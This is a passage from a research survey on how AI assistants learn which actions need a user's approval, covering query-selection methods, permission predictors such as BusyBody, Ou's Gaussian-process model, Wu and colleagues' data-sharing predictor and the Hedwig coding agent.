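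The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers that weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It usually acts on a policy picked according to these weights. It asks the mentor at random in some cases so that it keeps getting answers. It also asks whenever the new case is too far from every case in which the mentor demonstrated the proposed action.

The number of queries needed depends heavily on *n*, the number of dimensions the agent uses to compare cases. The proven limit on queries grows with the number of decisions, *T*, as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2). For a million decisions, leaving out constants and logarithms, that is 100,000 queries with one dimension and about 670,000 with eight. The limit on regret, calculated the same way, is 0.01 with one dimension and 0.44 with eight. These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do far better. But the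 proof provides almost no guarantee for an agent that must consider many features of an action and can ask only a few times.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must do useful work as well as avoid disaster, and whose actions permanently change which situations they face later. They say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two cases are, and when there are many dimensions, its query limit is still barely better than asking every time. They suggest that giving the agent data at the start could considerably reduce the number of questions.

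Mara's assistant would also have trouble judging which actions are similar. If it compared actions by the wording of their tool calls, it might treat deleting a newsletter as nearly the same as archiving it, and so not ask before deleting it.

A tired user breaks the condition that the mentor's policy is fixed, because Mara may refuse an action at nine in the morning and approve the same one at five. If the assistant treated her tiredness as part of the case, her answers might follow a fixed pattern, but the assistant would learn to do what Mara approves when she is tired. The proof guarantees only that the agent becomes nearly as safe as its mentor, and Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid high-stakes applications that have no reliably safe mentor. Their mentor also shows the agent what to do, whereas Mara reacts to a proposal and can approve it with a single careless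 click.

The proof also doesn't cover a change of mind. Suppose Mara starts a new job and now wants to read the newsletters in her field. An agent using this method would have many records of similar cases, all with the answer "archive", and would treat the new newsletters as familiar. Its random questions would get some up-to-date answers, but it would weigh them against all her earlier ones.

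## Which question should the agent ask next?

Active learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program chooses which examples a person labels. For Mara's assistant, an example is a proposed action and a label is her approval or refusal. Since she will answer only a few queries, choosing them well could help the assistant learn more from each answer.

The assistant can consider each action as it comes up and decide whether to ask. It can also look through a collection, such as everything in the inbox, and ask about the most useful item. Or it can make up a case and ask, for instance, whether it may ever erase a folder. Made-up cases let it learn about rare and serious actions in advance, though Mara may answer differently when the folder is real.

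### The most doubtful case or the most useful answer

The simplest rule, called uncertainty sampling, is to ask about the case where the user's answer is hardest to predict. The main alternative is to ask the question whose answer would most improve later decisions.

Suppose the assistant can send Mara one query today. It could ask whether to buy a concert ticket, which it thinks she is as likely to want as not, or whether to archive a delivery notice, which it is 80 percent sure she would be content with. Under uncertainty sampling, it asks about the ticket because it is less sure of her answer.

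Given the possible losses, asking about delivery notices is more useful than asking about the ticket. Suppose buying an unwanted ticket loses 20 units and missing a wanted one loses 5. If the user is equally likely to want the ticket or not, the agent does best not to buy without an answer. Its expected loss is then 2.5 units, which an answer would save. Wrongly archiving a delivery notice loses 4 units, so a 20% chance of error gives an expected loss of 0.8 units per notice. If one answer settles forty upcoming notices, it saves 32 units. Asking about the notices would still be better if the answer settled only four, because it would save 3.2 units.

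In 2007, Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling*, put this reasoning into a formula:

value of asking = *k* × (*B*′ − *B*) − *C*

Here *B* is the system's current expected benefit per decision, *B*′ is the expected benefit per decision after the answer, *C* is the cost of asking, and *k* is how many future decisions the system considers. With *C* = 1, asking about the ticket is worth 1.5 units and asking about the notices is worth 31. A large *k* leads to many questions early on, while a small *k* makes the system ask less often.

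The two rules can disagree even about a single decision if one mistake is much worse than the other. In the earlier folder example, a wrong erasure costs 100 units and a missed one costs 5. An answer is worth 2.5 units when the assistant has no idea what Mara wants, but 4.75 units when it is 95 percent sure she wants the folder erased, because it is then close to the point where it would erase the folder. Kapoor and colleagues also found, on a made-up data set, that the best question moved away from the most uncertain case when one kind of mistake cost ten times as much as the other.

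### Choosing which friends to label

Uncertainty sampling can still save effort. Fang and LeFevre (2010), in *Privacy Wizards for Social Networking Sites*, used it to predict which of a person's Facebook friends should see items such as their home address or date of birth. Their program asked the user about particular friends and estimated the probability *P* that the user would allow each of the others. It then calculated the entropy of each estimate:

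entropy = −*P* log *P* − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *P*)

The program next asked about the friends with the highest entropy, which peaks when *P* is 50 percent and is zero when *P* is 0 or 100 percent. Whenever the user stopped answering, the program used the labels collected so far to choose settings for the remaining friends.

Forty-five people, mostly the researchers' colleagues, labelled all their friends, so Fang and LeFevre could replay the process with different rules for choosing which friend to ask about next. The participants had 219 friends on average, and after 25 labels the program got more than 90 percent of the settings right. Its advantage over asking about random friends depended on how one-sided a person's answers were. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and average the accuracy over every point at which the user might have stopped labelling.

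| Share of friends who got the person's rarer answer | Most uncertain friends | Random friends | One default, corrected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 10 to 30% | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 30 to 50% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Choosing which questions to ask did not help when nearly all of a person's answers were the same. Approval queries tend to produce such uniform answers, since users approve the great majority of them.

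How the friends were described mattered more than which friends the user was asked about. Across all users, asking about friends for whom the user's answer was uncertain, instead of random friends, raised the score from 0.92 to 0.94. Describing friends by their social circles, instead of by profile details such as age and politics, raised it from 0.87 to 0.94. An assistant that describes emails only by length and time of day would probably gain little from choosing carefully which ones to ask about.

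### Fewer questions in practice

Kapoor and Horvitz tested their formula on BusyBody, a program that asks people whether they are busy so that it can learn when to interrupt them. They replayed two weeks of logs from two users. For a program manager, the formula led to 6 questions and 67.9 percent accuracy, compared with 88 questions and 66.7 percent accuracy when asking whenever the predicted probability was between 30 and 70 percent. For a developer, it led to 3 questions instead of 24, and 92.3 percent accuracy instead of 80.8. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 81 and 26 cases, so the differences in accuracy would be one case and three cases. The reduction in questions is much clearer than the improvement in accuracy.

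Kapoor and Horvitz (2008), in *Experience Sampling for Building Predictive User Models*, then ran a two-week field study with 37 colleagues. Each person's copy of BusyBody used one of four rules, one of which could also set aside old answers that no longer seemed to fit and bring them back later.

| When BusyBody asked | Questions per day | Accuracy after two weeks | Annoyance (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
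| At random times | 21.4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
| When most uncertain | 19.7 | 62.8% | 6.4 |
| When the answer was worth its cost | 16.2 | 71.0% | 6.2 |
| The same, with forgetting and recall | 4.7 | 69.8% | 4.9 |

With only nine or ten people per rule, the differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but the drop to 4.7 questions a day is too large to be explained that way. The annoyance ratings probably understate the benefit, because everyone also received about two random test questions an hour and couldn't tell them apart from the rest.

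In a survey afterwards, 24 of 36 participants said they would prefer the questions to stop after a training phase. Stopping would suit users whose wishes never change. Of the ten participants whose version asked the fewest questions, five were willing to let the questions continue, so people may tolerate ongoing questions if there are few of them.

BusyBody learned whether someone was busy at a given moment. Delegation preferences involve many more kinds of case, and the value of a question depends on how many of them its answer covers.

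### A model that spreads each answer

*Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) proposes a model of how far an answer about one case applies to other cases. The model is meant for agents that use software tools under a human supervisor, but it can be explained using the example of Mara.

The model describes each case, *x*, by the proposed action and its context. The action includes the tool, the details of the call and the thing it affects, and the context includes the task and what has happened so far. A hidden function *f*(*x*) represents the user's tolerance for that case, and the probability of approval is:

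P(approve) = Φ(*f*(*x*))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the area under a bell curve to the left of a value. A tolerance of 0 means a 50 percent chance of approval, 1 means 84 percent, 2 means 98 percent and −1 means 16 percent. The model therefore predicts that a user's answers will be less consistent near the boundary, where tolerance is 0, than far from it.

The agent can't observe *f*, so it represents what it knows with a Gaussian process. This gives the tolerance for every case a bell-shaped range of plausible values and links the cases, so that an answer about one shifts the estimates for others. The strength of the link between two cases is a product:

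link = similarity of the actions × similarity of the contexts × closeness in time

Because the three are multiplied, an answer carries over only if none of them is close to zero. The last one discounts old answers:

closeness in time = exp(−|*t* − *t*′|/*λ*)

Here |*t* − *t*′| is the time between the two cases, and *λ* sets how quickly answers lose influence. An answer's link to a new case falls to 37 percent of its original strength after a time *λ*, and to 5 percent after 3*λ*. Answers only lose influence with age in Ou's formula, whereas Kapoor and Horvitz's program could bring old answers back into use, which would suit someone whose wishes alternate between workdays and holidays.

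A small calculation shows how little one answer does in this model. Suppose the agent starts with an average tolerance of 0 and a variance of 1 for every case, and Mara then approves one action. The chance that she will approve another is ½ + arcsin(link/2)/π:

| The new action, compared with the approved one | Link | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|
| The same, right away | 1 | 67% |
| Half as similar, right away | 0.5 | 58% |
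| The same, after a gap of *λ* | 0.37 | 56% |
| Half as similar, after a gap of *λ* | 0.18 | 53% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 50% |

With many answers there is no exact formula, so Ou uses a standard approximation that finds the most plausible tolerances and fits a bell curve around them. If *μ* is the estimated tolerance for a new case and *σ*² is the remaining uncertainty, the predicted chance of approval is:

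Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *σ*²))

With *μ* = 2, the prediction is 98 percent if the agent is certain of the tolerance but 81 percent if *σ* is 2. The prediction moves closer to 50 percent when the agent has little evidence.

The agent allows an action if the predicted chance of approval is above a high threshold, blocks it if the chance is below a low one, and asks in between. Approval to write a file in one project folder raises the prediction for writing in a similar folder, and refusal to let the agent delete a database table lowers the prediction for emptying a table. The agent starts by asking about any tool unlike those it has used before.

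Ou uses the same three-way split as the cost rule, but tunes a single pair of thresholds for all actions, however serious a mistake would be.

The model also learns what the user would approve, which isn't quite a delegation preference. If Mara approves every purchase but wants to see each one first, her approvals will raise the estimated tolerance until the agent stops asking. This happens because the ask region represents only the agent's uncertainty and doesn't account for her wish to be consulted.

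### What the simulation found

Ou's test used a simulated supervisor and agent, because no public data set follows one supervisor's approvals over time. The agent had 18 tools and 7 kinds of task, and the things it acted on had 8 levels of sensitivity. The supervisor's trust grew gradually and changed abruptly halfway through. When trust was low, the supervisor vetoed actions that were both irreversible and sensitive.

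Each of the six runs had 1,500 decisions, and the agent learned from the first 560. Ou tuned the thresholds on the next 490 and kept them fixed for the last 450. For comparison, another learner treated every tool separately, so an answer about one tool never affected another.

| Learner and phase | Settled without asking | Correct when it did | False-allow rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked actions, tuning phase | 68.4% | 97.3% | 2.4% |
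| Linked actions, final phase | 64.4% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Separate tools, tuning phase | 100% | 68.8% | 2.7% |
| Separate tools, final phase | 93.3% | 70.5% | 0.7% |

The two learners have similar false-allow rates, so most of the extra mistakes by the learner with separate tools must have been refusals of actions the supervisor would have approved. Linking the actions mainly made the agent more useful at about the same level of safety. It also raised accuracy from 66.7 to 98.7 percent on a kind of file-writing action that the agent had never asked about.

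The model probably did better in these results than it would with a real user. It was given attributes of each action, such as reversibility and sensitivity, and the simulated supervisor's veto depended on the same attributes. Mara's reasons for a veto may include things the agent never records, such as a quarrel with the shop. The simulation also didn't account for users getting tired of answering.

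Over the last two phases, the agent sent 508 queries, compared with 940 if it had asked about everything. The shares in the table imply only about 315, so the higher count probably includes queries from before Ou had tuned the thresholds. Neither figure covers the 560 decisions of the learning phase, when the agent asked often. Ou wanted the agent to approve 85 to 90 percent of actions alone, but it settled about two-thirds. The simulation therefore shows that a model of this kind can roughly halve a large number of queries, but it provides little evidence about an agent with only seven answers to learn from.

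### Why the doubtful cases were not the best ones to ask about

Ou expected questions about actions in the uncertain "ask" region to be the most informative, and compared them with the same number of questions about random actions. The targeted questions gave 76.5 percent accuracy in placing actions on the right side of the boundary, and the random ones gave 78.4 percent. Targeting therefore brought no visible gain, but results varied by two to four points between runs, so the difference doesn't show that random questions are better.

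Ou's explanation is that the agent stops asking about a kind of action once it becomes confident about it. If the supervisor's tolerance then changes, the agent gets no new answers to correct its estimate. This is the one-sided feedback problem again, and discounting old answers was not enough to solve it.

But a change in the supervisor can't be the whole explanation, because random questions did better by 3.3 points in a further test without the abrupt change, compared with 0.4 points with it. Early mistakes probably matter too, because an agent that is confidently wrong about a kind of action won't ask about it either. Ou also points to the imbalance between approvals and refusals, which fits what Fang and LeFevre found. In the BusyBody field study, too, the rule of asking when most uncertain had the lowest accuracy of the four.

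An approval query can protect the user from a doubtful action and teach the agent about the user's preferences. Ou concludes that the ask region works for protection but is a poor guide to which queries would teach the agent something. Mara's assistant should still ask before any doubtful action that could do harm. It should also use a few queries to check areas that look settled, starting with those where it acts most often or where a mistake would be worst. Ou suggests a rule that weighs the expected information from an answer against the age of the existing evidence, but hasn't tested one.

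### Choosing without probabilities

Calculating the value of an answer requires probabilities, and seven answers are too few to estimate them well. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes a way to choose questions without probabilities. In the paper, a simulated robot must complete a task without causing side effects that its user hasn't permitted. It divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it isn't sure it may change. It leaves the uncertain ones alone unless the user permits it to change them.

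The robot first discards pointless questions. In one example, it has to reach a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The other good routes go through a door that the robot would have to open, and two of them also require it to move a box. A third box and another door aren't on any route that could turn out to be best, so the robot never asks about them. Mara's assistant could likewise skip questions about her savings if no sensible way of booking a trip involves them.

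The robot then compares the remaining questions by their regret. For any set of user wishes, a question's regret is how much better the robot's plan could have been if it had asked something else. Following the minimax-regret rule, the robot asks the question whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose Mara needs a dentist's appointment on Thursday. The assistant could make room by moving a client meeting, worth 10 units, or pay 20 dollars for an evening slot, worth 6. It needs her permission for either and can ask only one question. If it asks about the fee, the worst case is that she refuses but would have let it move the meeting, so it loses 10 units. If it asks about the meeting, the worst case is that she refuses but would have approved the fee, so it loses 6. Under the rule, the assistant therefore asks about the meeting.

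That choice looks poor if the assistant has good reason to think there is a 10 percent chance Mara would let it move the meeting and a 90 percent chance she would let it pay the fee. Asking about the meeting would then be worth 1 unit on average, and asking about the fee would be worth 5.4 units. Minimax regret makes more sense early on, when the assistant could only guess at these probabilities.

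Zhang and colleagues tested the rule in 1,500 simulated floor plans with ten carpets each. Its advantage over a simpler greedy method and over random questions was largest when the robot could ask about four out of ten relevant carpets. When the robot could ask about nearly all of them, every method did well.

A later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020), deals with an agent that knows of no permitted plan and asks one question at a time until it finds one or rules them all out. This paper does use probabilities. In its small example, two plans share a side effect that the user has a 50 percent chance of accepting, and each plan also has its own side effect with a 60 percent chance of being accepted. If the agent picks the plan most likely to be permitted and first asks about that plan's most acceptable side effect, it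 needs 2.24 questions on average. Asking first about the shared side effect reduces the average to 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans at once. Similarly, if every way of replacing Mara's cancelled flight requires a payment, the assistant should ask about the payment before it asks about airlines.

### How to put the question

The form of a question also affects how much the agent can learn from it. Mara's refusal of the 60-dollar purchase, for instance, still has several possible explanations. If the purchase was a lamp, the assistant could follow up in several ways:

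| Form | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Single action | "May I buy this 45-dollar lamp?" |
| Category | "May I make purchases under 20 dollars without asking you?" |
| Contrast | "Would you have approved the same lamp from another shop?" |
| Reason | "Why did you turn it down?" |

A question about a single action is easy to understand, and a mistaken yes permits only one purchase. Fang and LeFevre chose this form because people find concrete examples easier to reason about than whole privacy policies. But the answer teaches the agent little. If Mara refuses the 45-dollar lamp as well, every explanation is still possible.

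A category question can settle many decisions at once. The agent can also use one to ask directly whether she wants to be consulted, which a single approval never shows. People seem to like general questions, at least when they teach robots. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared questions about whether an attempt was right, requests for a demonstration, and questions about a feature of the task, such as whether the height matters when pouring salt. When volunteers played the robot, about 82 percent of their questions were about features, according to Neuroscience News' *Teach Your Robot Well*. Georgia Tech reported that 72 percent of the people who later taught the robot called such questions the smartest. People may still answer them inaccurately, though, and it is probably easier to say what matters when pouring salt than to foresee a year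 of purchases.

Mara may say yes to a category question without thinking of the exceptions. A no can also be hard to interpret. If a category contains four kinds of purchase and there is a 90 percent chance that she would accept each one, independently of the others, the chance that she would accept all four is only 66 percent. If she says no, the agent still doesn't know which kind she objects to. The agent could help her by showing borderline examples with the question. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) describes models that generate such edge cases for users to label.

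A contrast question changes one feature of a case and keeps the rest the same. If Mara would have bought the lamp from another shop, the price and the item can't have been the problem. The two cases must differ only in that feature, though, and Mara has to keep both in mind.

Asking Mara which of two actions she prefers doesn't reveal where her delegation boundary is. In Ou's notation, the probability that a user prefers action *i* to action *j* is Φ(*f*ᵢ − *f*ⱼ), which stays the same if every tolerance rises or falls by the same amount. Mara may prefer that the assistant move an internal meeting rather than a client meeting and still not want it to move either. Asking her to approve a single action avoids this problem because her answer depends on whether that action is within her own limit. Preferences between actions are still useful for finding the option a person likes best, and *POLAR*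 (2022), a toolbox for robots that learn from people, accepts them alongside ratings and suggestions.

Asking for a reason can rule out most of the explanations at once, including ones the agent would never have thought to test. But this question takes the most effort to answer. Mara may give a vague reply, or a reason that sounds sensible but doesn't predict what she will do next time. She may also have to reveal something private, a risk that Dong and colleagues raise about clarifying questions in general. The value of an open question is also harder to calculate. Dong and colleagues limited their agent to questions with a fixed set of answers so that it could work out the consequences of each answer.

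When Mara refuses a purchase, the assistant could offer her a few reasons as buttons: too expensive, wrong item, wrong shop, "I want to approve every purchase", "never buy things for me" and "something else". Explaining herself would then take one extra tap. The assistant should leave out the buttons when it expects no more purchases, because her reason couldn't improve any later decision.

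## How well do existing systems predict a user's permissions?

Several systems predict people's permission decisions, with published accuracies from about 67 to 97 percent. If a user approves nine actions in ten, a program that approves everything is right 90 percent of the time, so each result has to be compared with the accuracy of a fixed answer. False allows, where the system approves an action the user would have denied, also need to be counted separately.

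### Phone permissions

Choosing the permissions for all the apps on a phone takes well over a hundred decisions, according to *It's Automatic* (Spice, 2016). *Follow My Recommendations* (Liu, Andersen et al., 2016) tested an assistant that asked users a few questions and then recommended which permissions to block. An earlier draft, *To Deny, or Not to Deny* (2016), describes the design. The researchers collected the settings of 84 Android users after a week of daily reminders about what their apps were accessing. A program grouped users with similar settings into seven profiles. A decision tree then picked at most five yes-or-no questions to match each new user to a profile.

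Of the 84 users, 67 fell into one permissive profile, and 81 percent of all settings were "allow". Using profiles raised the program's F1 score from 74.2 to 90.0 percent. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives it finds). But if "allow" is the positive class, a program that allowed everything would score 89.6 percent.

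The field test is better evidence. Of its 72 participants, 49 used the assistant. They adopted 78.7 percent of its recommendations and later changed only 5.1 percent of those settings, despite more daily reminders. Most of the suggested blocks were therefore acceptable, but these figures don't measure how many blocks the assistant failed to suggest. In the draft's smaller sample, people accepted 123 suggestions and blocked 85 other permissions on the same day, so the assistant had found about 59 percent of what they wanted to block.

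*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017) studied whether a user's answer about an app still holds when the circumstances change. For an average of 32 days, 131 people answered a phone prompt about once a day on whether they would have allowed a recent request for data. They said they would have refused 60 percent of the 4,224 requests. Refusing had no effect on the app, which may be why they refused much more often than Liu's participants, who could lose features they used.

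Android at the time asked the user when an app first requested a type of data and applied that answer from then on. Wijesekera and colleagues compared this rule with a model that also used whether the requesting app was visible, which app the person was using, and how they had answered in similar circumstances. The model learned from the other 130 participants and from the user's own first answers. The table shows median accuracy.

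| Method | "Contextuals" | "Defaulters" | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 44.1% | 6.0% | 25.0% |
| Ask once per app and type of data (about 12 questions) | 64.5% | 93.3% | 84.6% |
| Model, no answers from the user | 56.2% | 86.4% | 66.6% |
| Model, 12 answers from the user | about 80% | nearly 100% | 96.8% |

Defaulters refused either less than 10 percent or more than 90 percent of requests, so a few answers were enough to predict the rest. The other participants, called Contextuals, gave answers that depended on whether the app was visible. Because 53 percent of the participants were Defaulters, the median participant was probably one of them, so the 96.8 percent describes someone who is easy to predict. The figure of about 80 percent for Contextuals comes from the researchers' statement that the model made 43 percent fewer errors for them than Android's rule did. The accuracy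 for someone like Mara, who allows some things and not others, would probably be closer to 80 percent.

The choice of questions also seemed to matter. When the model learned from about 24 randomly selected answers per person, its median accuracy was 92.2 percent. It did better with 12 answers, each about a different combination of app, data type and visibility. The two tests divided the data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it supports spreading early questions over many kinds of cases.

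### What people let an assistant share

Agents may request many more types of data than phone apps do. Wu and colleagues asked 205 people recruited online to imagine training a personal assistant, and excluded two for invalid responses. One task was to retrieve last year's tax filing. Participants chose which data they thought each task needed, and then whether the assistant could share it. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, to imitate an agent's mistakes.

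The table combines the two answers that asked the assistant to check again next time.

| Domain | Always share | Never share | Ask me next time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 55.6% | 2.9% | 41.5% |
| Health and fitness | 48.9% | 7.7% | 43.4% |
| Smart home | 41.6% | 9.3% | 49.1% |
| Travel | 36.0% | 10.5% | 53.5% |
| Shopping | 32.2% | 12.0% | 55.8% |
| Work and productivity | 30.8% | 8.6% | 60.6% |
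| Social | 30.4% | 8.1% | 61.5% |
| Finance | 22.2% | 16.9% | 60.9% |

People said "always" less often for finance than for entertainment, and most of the difference went to "ask me next time" rather than "never". This fits the idea that higher stakes increase people's desire to be consulted more than their desire to forbid something.

In the entertainment and smart home domains, about 85 percent of participants either allowed every request or refused every one, but only 32 to 44 percent did so in shopping, finance and travel. A user's answer to one request is therefore much better evidence of their next answer in the same domain for entertainment than for finance.

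Some answers were probably mistakes, since participants shared data about 78 percent of the time when they wrongly believed a task needed it. A program that learns from such answers will learn to share unnecessary data, and doing so will raise its accuracy score.

### A predictor with two sources

Wu and colleagues' predictor combines a person's own history with patterns from other people. A language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, receives a short description of the user, including their age range, education and attitudes to AI and privacy. It also receives the user's past decisions, each with the task, tool, type of data and answer. It then predicts whether the user would allow a new request and gives a confidence level. Because the history is ordinary text, the model can predict decisions about types of data that nobody has asked the user about.

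The second source is collaborative filtering, the method that online shops use to recommend products bought by similar customers. The program represents each user and each kind of request by a list of numbers. It repeatedly averages each list with those of its neighbours, where a user and a request are neighbours if the user has answered that request. The score for a new pair is the dot product of the two lists:

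score = *u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ

Here the *u* values describe the user and the *r* values describe the request. A high score means the user will probably allow the request. When collaborative filtering gives a high-confidence prediction, as it did for 35 percent of requests, the predictor adds that prediction to the language model's prompt.

To test the predictor, the researchers divided each person's tasks into five parts and predicted the answers in each part from the other four. They also tried giving the language model less of the history. The accuracies marked "about" are calculated from the published error rates.

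| Past tasks the predictor could use | Accuracy | Allowed, of requests the user refused | Refused, of requests the user allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2 to 8 | about 82% | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3 to 12 | about 84% | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4 to 16 (all) | 85.1% | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few tasks improved accuracy the most, by 10.8 percentage points, but mainly by reducing wrong refusals. Among requests where the user had said "never", the share that the predictor would have allowed fell only from 30.6 to 25.4 percent, and was still 15.2 percent with the full history. In those cases, an agent that relied on the predictions would have shared data against the user's wishes.

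### What the accuracy figures leave out

A single task can require several permissions, so a history of one to four tasks contains more answers than tasks. The test used 7,563 decisions from 181 people, or about 42 each. An average full history contained four-fifths of those, about 33, so the smallest history held about eight. The improvement from so few decisions is encouraging, but it doesn't show what an agent could learn from one or two approvals.

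Of the 7,563 decisions, 5,244 were approvals, so a program that always allowed sharing would have been right 69.3 percent of the time, slightly more often than the predictor with no history. Per 100 requests, the predictor makes about 9 false allows and 24 wrong refusals, while the always-allow program would make 31 false allows and no wrong refusals. The predictor is the better choice if a false allow is at least 1.12 times as bad as a wrong refusal, which is surely true for most personal data.

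The most serious omission is the one-time answers, which made up 55.5 percent of the total. The researchers scored only "always" and "never", and they also left out 22 people who had given too few of these standing answers. The test therefore shows how well the predictor can tell "always" from "never" when the user has chosen one of them, but not whether it can identify a user who wants to be asked.

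If every one-time answer expressed a real wish to be consulted again, a predictor that settled every request itself would match the user's preference in only about 38 percent of cases (85.1 percent of the 44.5 percent without a one-time answer). This estimate is probably too low, because some participants might have switched to "always" after seeing the assistant work well. But for those who wouldn't have, sharing without asking is a false allow.

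Mara has set no standing rules, so by this scoring she has no history at all.

The predictor was 94.4 percent accurate on its most confident predictions, but these covered only 25.9 percent of the scored requests. Out of 100 such requests, it would decide 26, get one or two of them wrong, and send 74 back to the user. Nobody measured how often it would have been confident about requests where people wanted to be asked, so in real use its coverage could be higher or lower, and it could wrongly allow more requests than you would expect from 94.4 percent accuracy.

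Collaborative filtering alone did slightly better than the combination at its strictest setting, with 95.8 percent accuracy and 27.3 percent coverage. The language model alone reached 89.9 percent accuracy and 18.8 percent coverage. The language model's stated confidence may be less reliable than collaborative filtering's scores for identifying likely mistakes. But collaborative filtering can't handle types of data it has never seen, which an agent with new tools will constantly encounter. Newer language models may also do better than o3-mini, which was already an older model when the study came out in November 2025.

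The requests that the predictor decided with high confidence were probably the easy ones. With the full history and no confidence threshold, its predictions were always correct for fitness goals and hobbies, on which people largely agreed. For payment details, its predictions were correct 59.1 percent of the time, and it refused 87.5 percent of the requests that users would always have allowed. Wrongly withholding a card number is safer than wrongly sharing one, but an assistant that withheld Mara's payment details this often would save her few questions about purchases.

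### A user at 49 percent

Accuracy varied widely between users. The predictor was right more than 90 percent of the time for 35.4 percent of users, and made no mistakes for 12.7 percent. Accuracy averaged 69.7 percent for the fifth of users it predicted worst. These users had somewhat shorter histories than the fifth it predicted best, about 9 tasks compared with 12. The two groups didn't differ significantly in their stated trust in AI or concern about privacy, so an agent couldn't have identified the worst-predicted users in advance by asking about these attitudes.

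For one user, accuracy was 49 percent, about the same as tossing a coin. This user was generally willing to share data for smart home, travel and health tasks but tended to refuse for social, finance and shopping tasks. Wu and colleagues suspect that when the history contained more tasks from the first group, the system predicted approvals for the second group too, and that when it contained more refusals, the system also predicted refusals for the first group.

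This user's approval rates had a standard deviation of 0.43 across domains, which is possible only if they allowed nearly everything in some domains and very little in others. A rule that repeated their usual answer in each domain would therefore have been right most of the time, as long as it had at least one answer from each. The predictor had enough information to detect that the answers differed by domain, but it seems to have used them to estimate how permissive the user was in general.

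Suggestions from similar users can add to this problem. For the users with the lowest accuracy, 10.5 percent of the suggestions in the prompt were wrong, compared with 0.5 percent for those with the highest, and the language model tended to follow even the wrong ones. Someone with an unusual combination of preferences has few similar users to learn from. If most people who let an assistant archive newsletters also let it reorder groceries, that pattern will mislead the assistant about Mara if she likes to do her own shopping.

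### Hedwig, which learns from each decision

Wu and colleagues' predictor covers only data sharing. Hedwig, the programming agent that Shukla and colleagues presented in May 2026, also learns which actions need the user's approval. It has three mechanisms.

Hard constraints come first. A developer can type a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/", and Hedwig shows its interpretation of the rule. Once the developer confirms that interpretation, ordinary software enforces the rule regardless of what the language model proposes.

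If no constraint applies, a classifier scores the proposed action using 13 features. These include the size of the change, how much of the program it could affect, whether it involves security, how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions, and the language model's confidence. The classifier uses logistic regression:

score = 1/(1 + e^−(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₃*x*₁₃))

Each *x* is the value of a feature, each *w* is the weight given to it, and *b* is a constant. The designers choose the starting weights. After each decision, the classifier compares its score with the answer, which counts as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and moves every weight a small step:

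new *w* = old *w* + step size × (answer − score) × *x*

The classifier's weights barely change when the user approves an action it predicted they would approve, but change a lot after a refusal it didn't predict. Hedwig keeps separate weights for each code project, so approvals in one project don't affect its predictions in another.

The third mechanism stores the developer's corrections as short text and adds the relevant ones to later prompts. In a demonstration, a developer told Hedwig to keep the existing structure of a program's responses. During a related task in the next session, Hedwig retrieved that instruction and didn't ask about the structure again. Corrections change what the model proposes, while the classifier decides whether the proposal needs approval. A developer can also withdraw trust for one topic without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

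In the demonstration, Hedwig acted silently on scores above 0.90. Between 0.20 and 0.90 it acted but marked the action for later review, and it asked only below 0.20. If the score is read as the probability of approval, then under the cost rule, asking only below 0.20 makes sense when a wrong action is just 1.25 times as bad as a query. That threshold may be reasonable for code that is easy to restore from an earlier version, but it would be a poor one for Mara's email, because she can't take back a message once someone has read it.

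Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two invented developers. The cautious one refused all changes to the program's public interface, data structures and configuration, and the permissive one approved 19 of 20 proposals. Hedwig learned from 20 made-up decisions for each, repeated three times. It then carried out two small programming tasks with 11 operations in all. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations each developer would have wanted to review. The researchers ran the same tasks with Claude Code, with and without written instructions describing the developer.

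| Agent | Developer | Check-ins | Wanted check-ins made | Needless check-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | Cautious | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Hedwig | Permissive | 4 | None wanted | 4 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Cautious | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Claude Code with instructions | Permissive | 0 | None wanted | 0 |
| Claude Code without instructions | Cautious | 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

Hedwig made every check-in the cautious developer wanted, but it interrupted the permissive one almost as often. The number of check-ins differed by only two between the two opposite histories, partly because Hedwig is designed to keep asking about some structural changes even for developers it treats as trusted. The test, which Shukla and colleagues call illustrative, used one run, 11 operations and no real developers. It shows that the mechanism works but provides very little evidence of how accurate it would be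 in practice.

Another result raises doubts about what the classifier learned. In a separate exercise with 15 decisions per invented developer, the classifier's weight on the risk of a type of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. According to the paper, an increase pushes towards automatic approval, which would mean that the cautious developer's refusals made Hedwig more likely to approve risky types of change automatically. The paper may have the sign the wrong way round.

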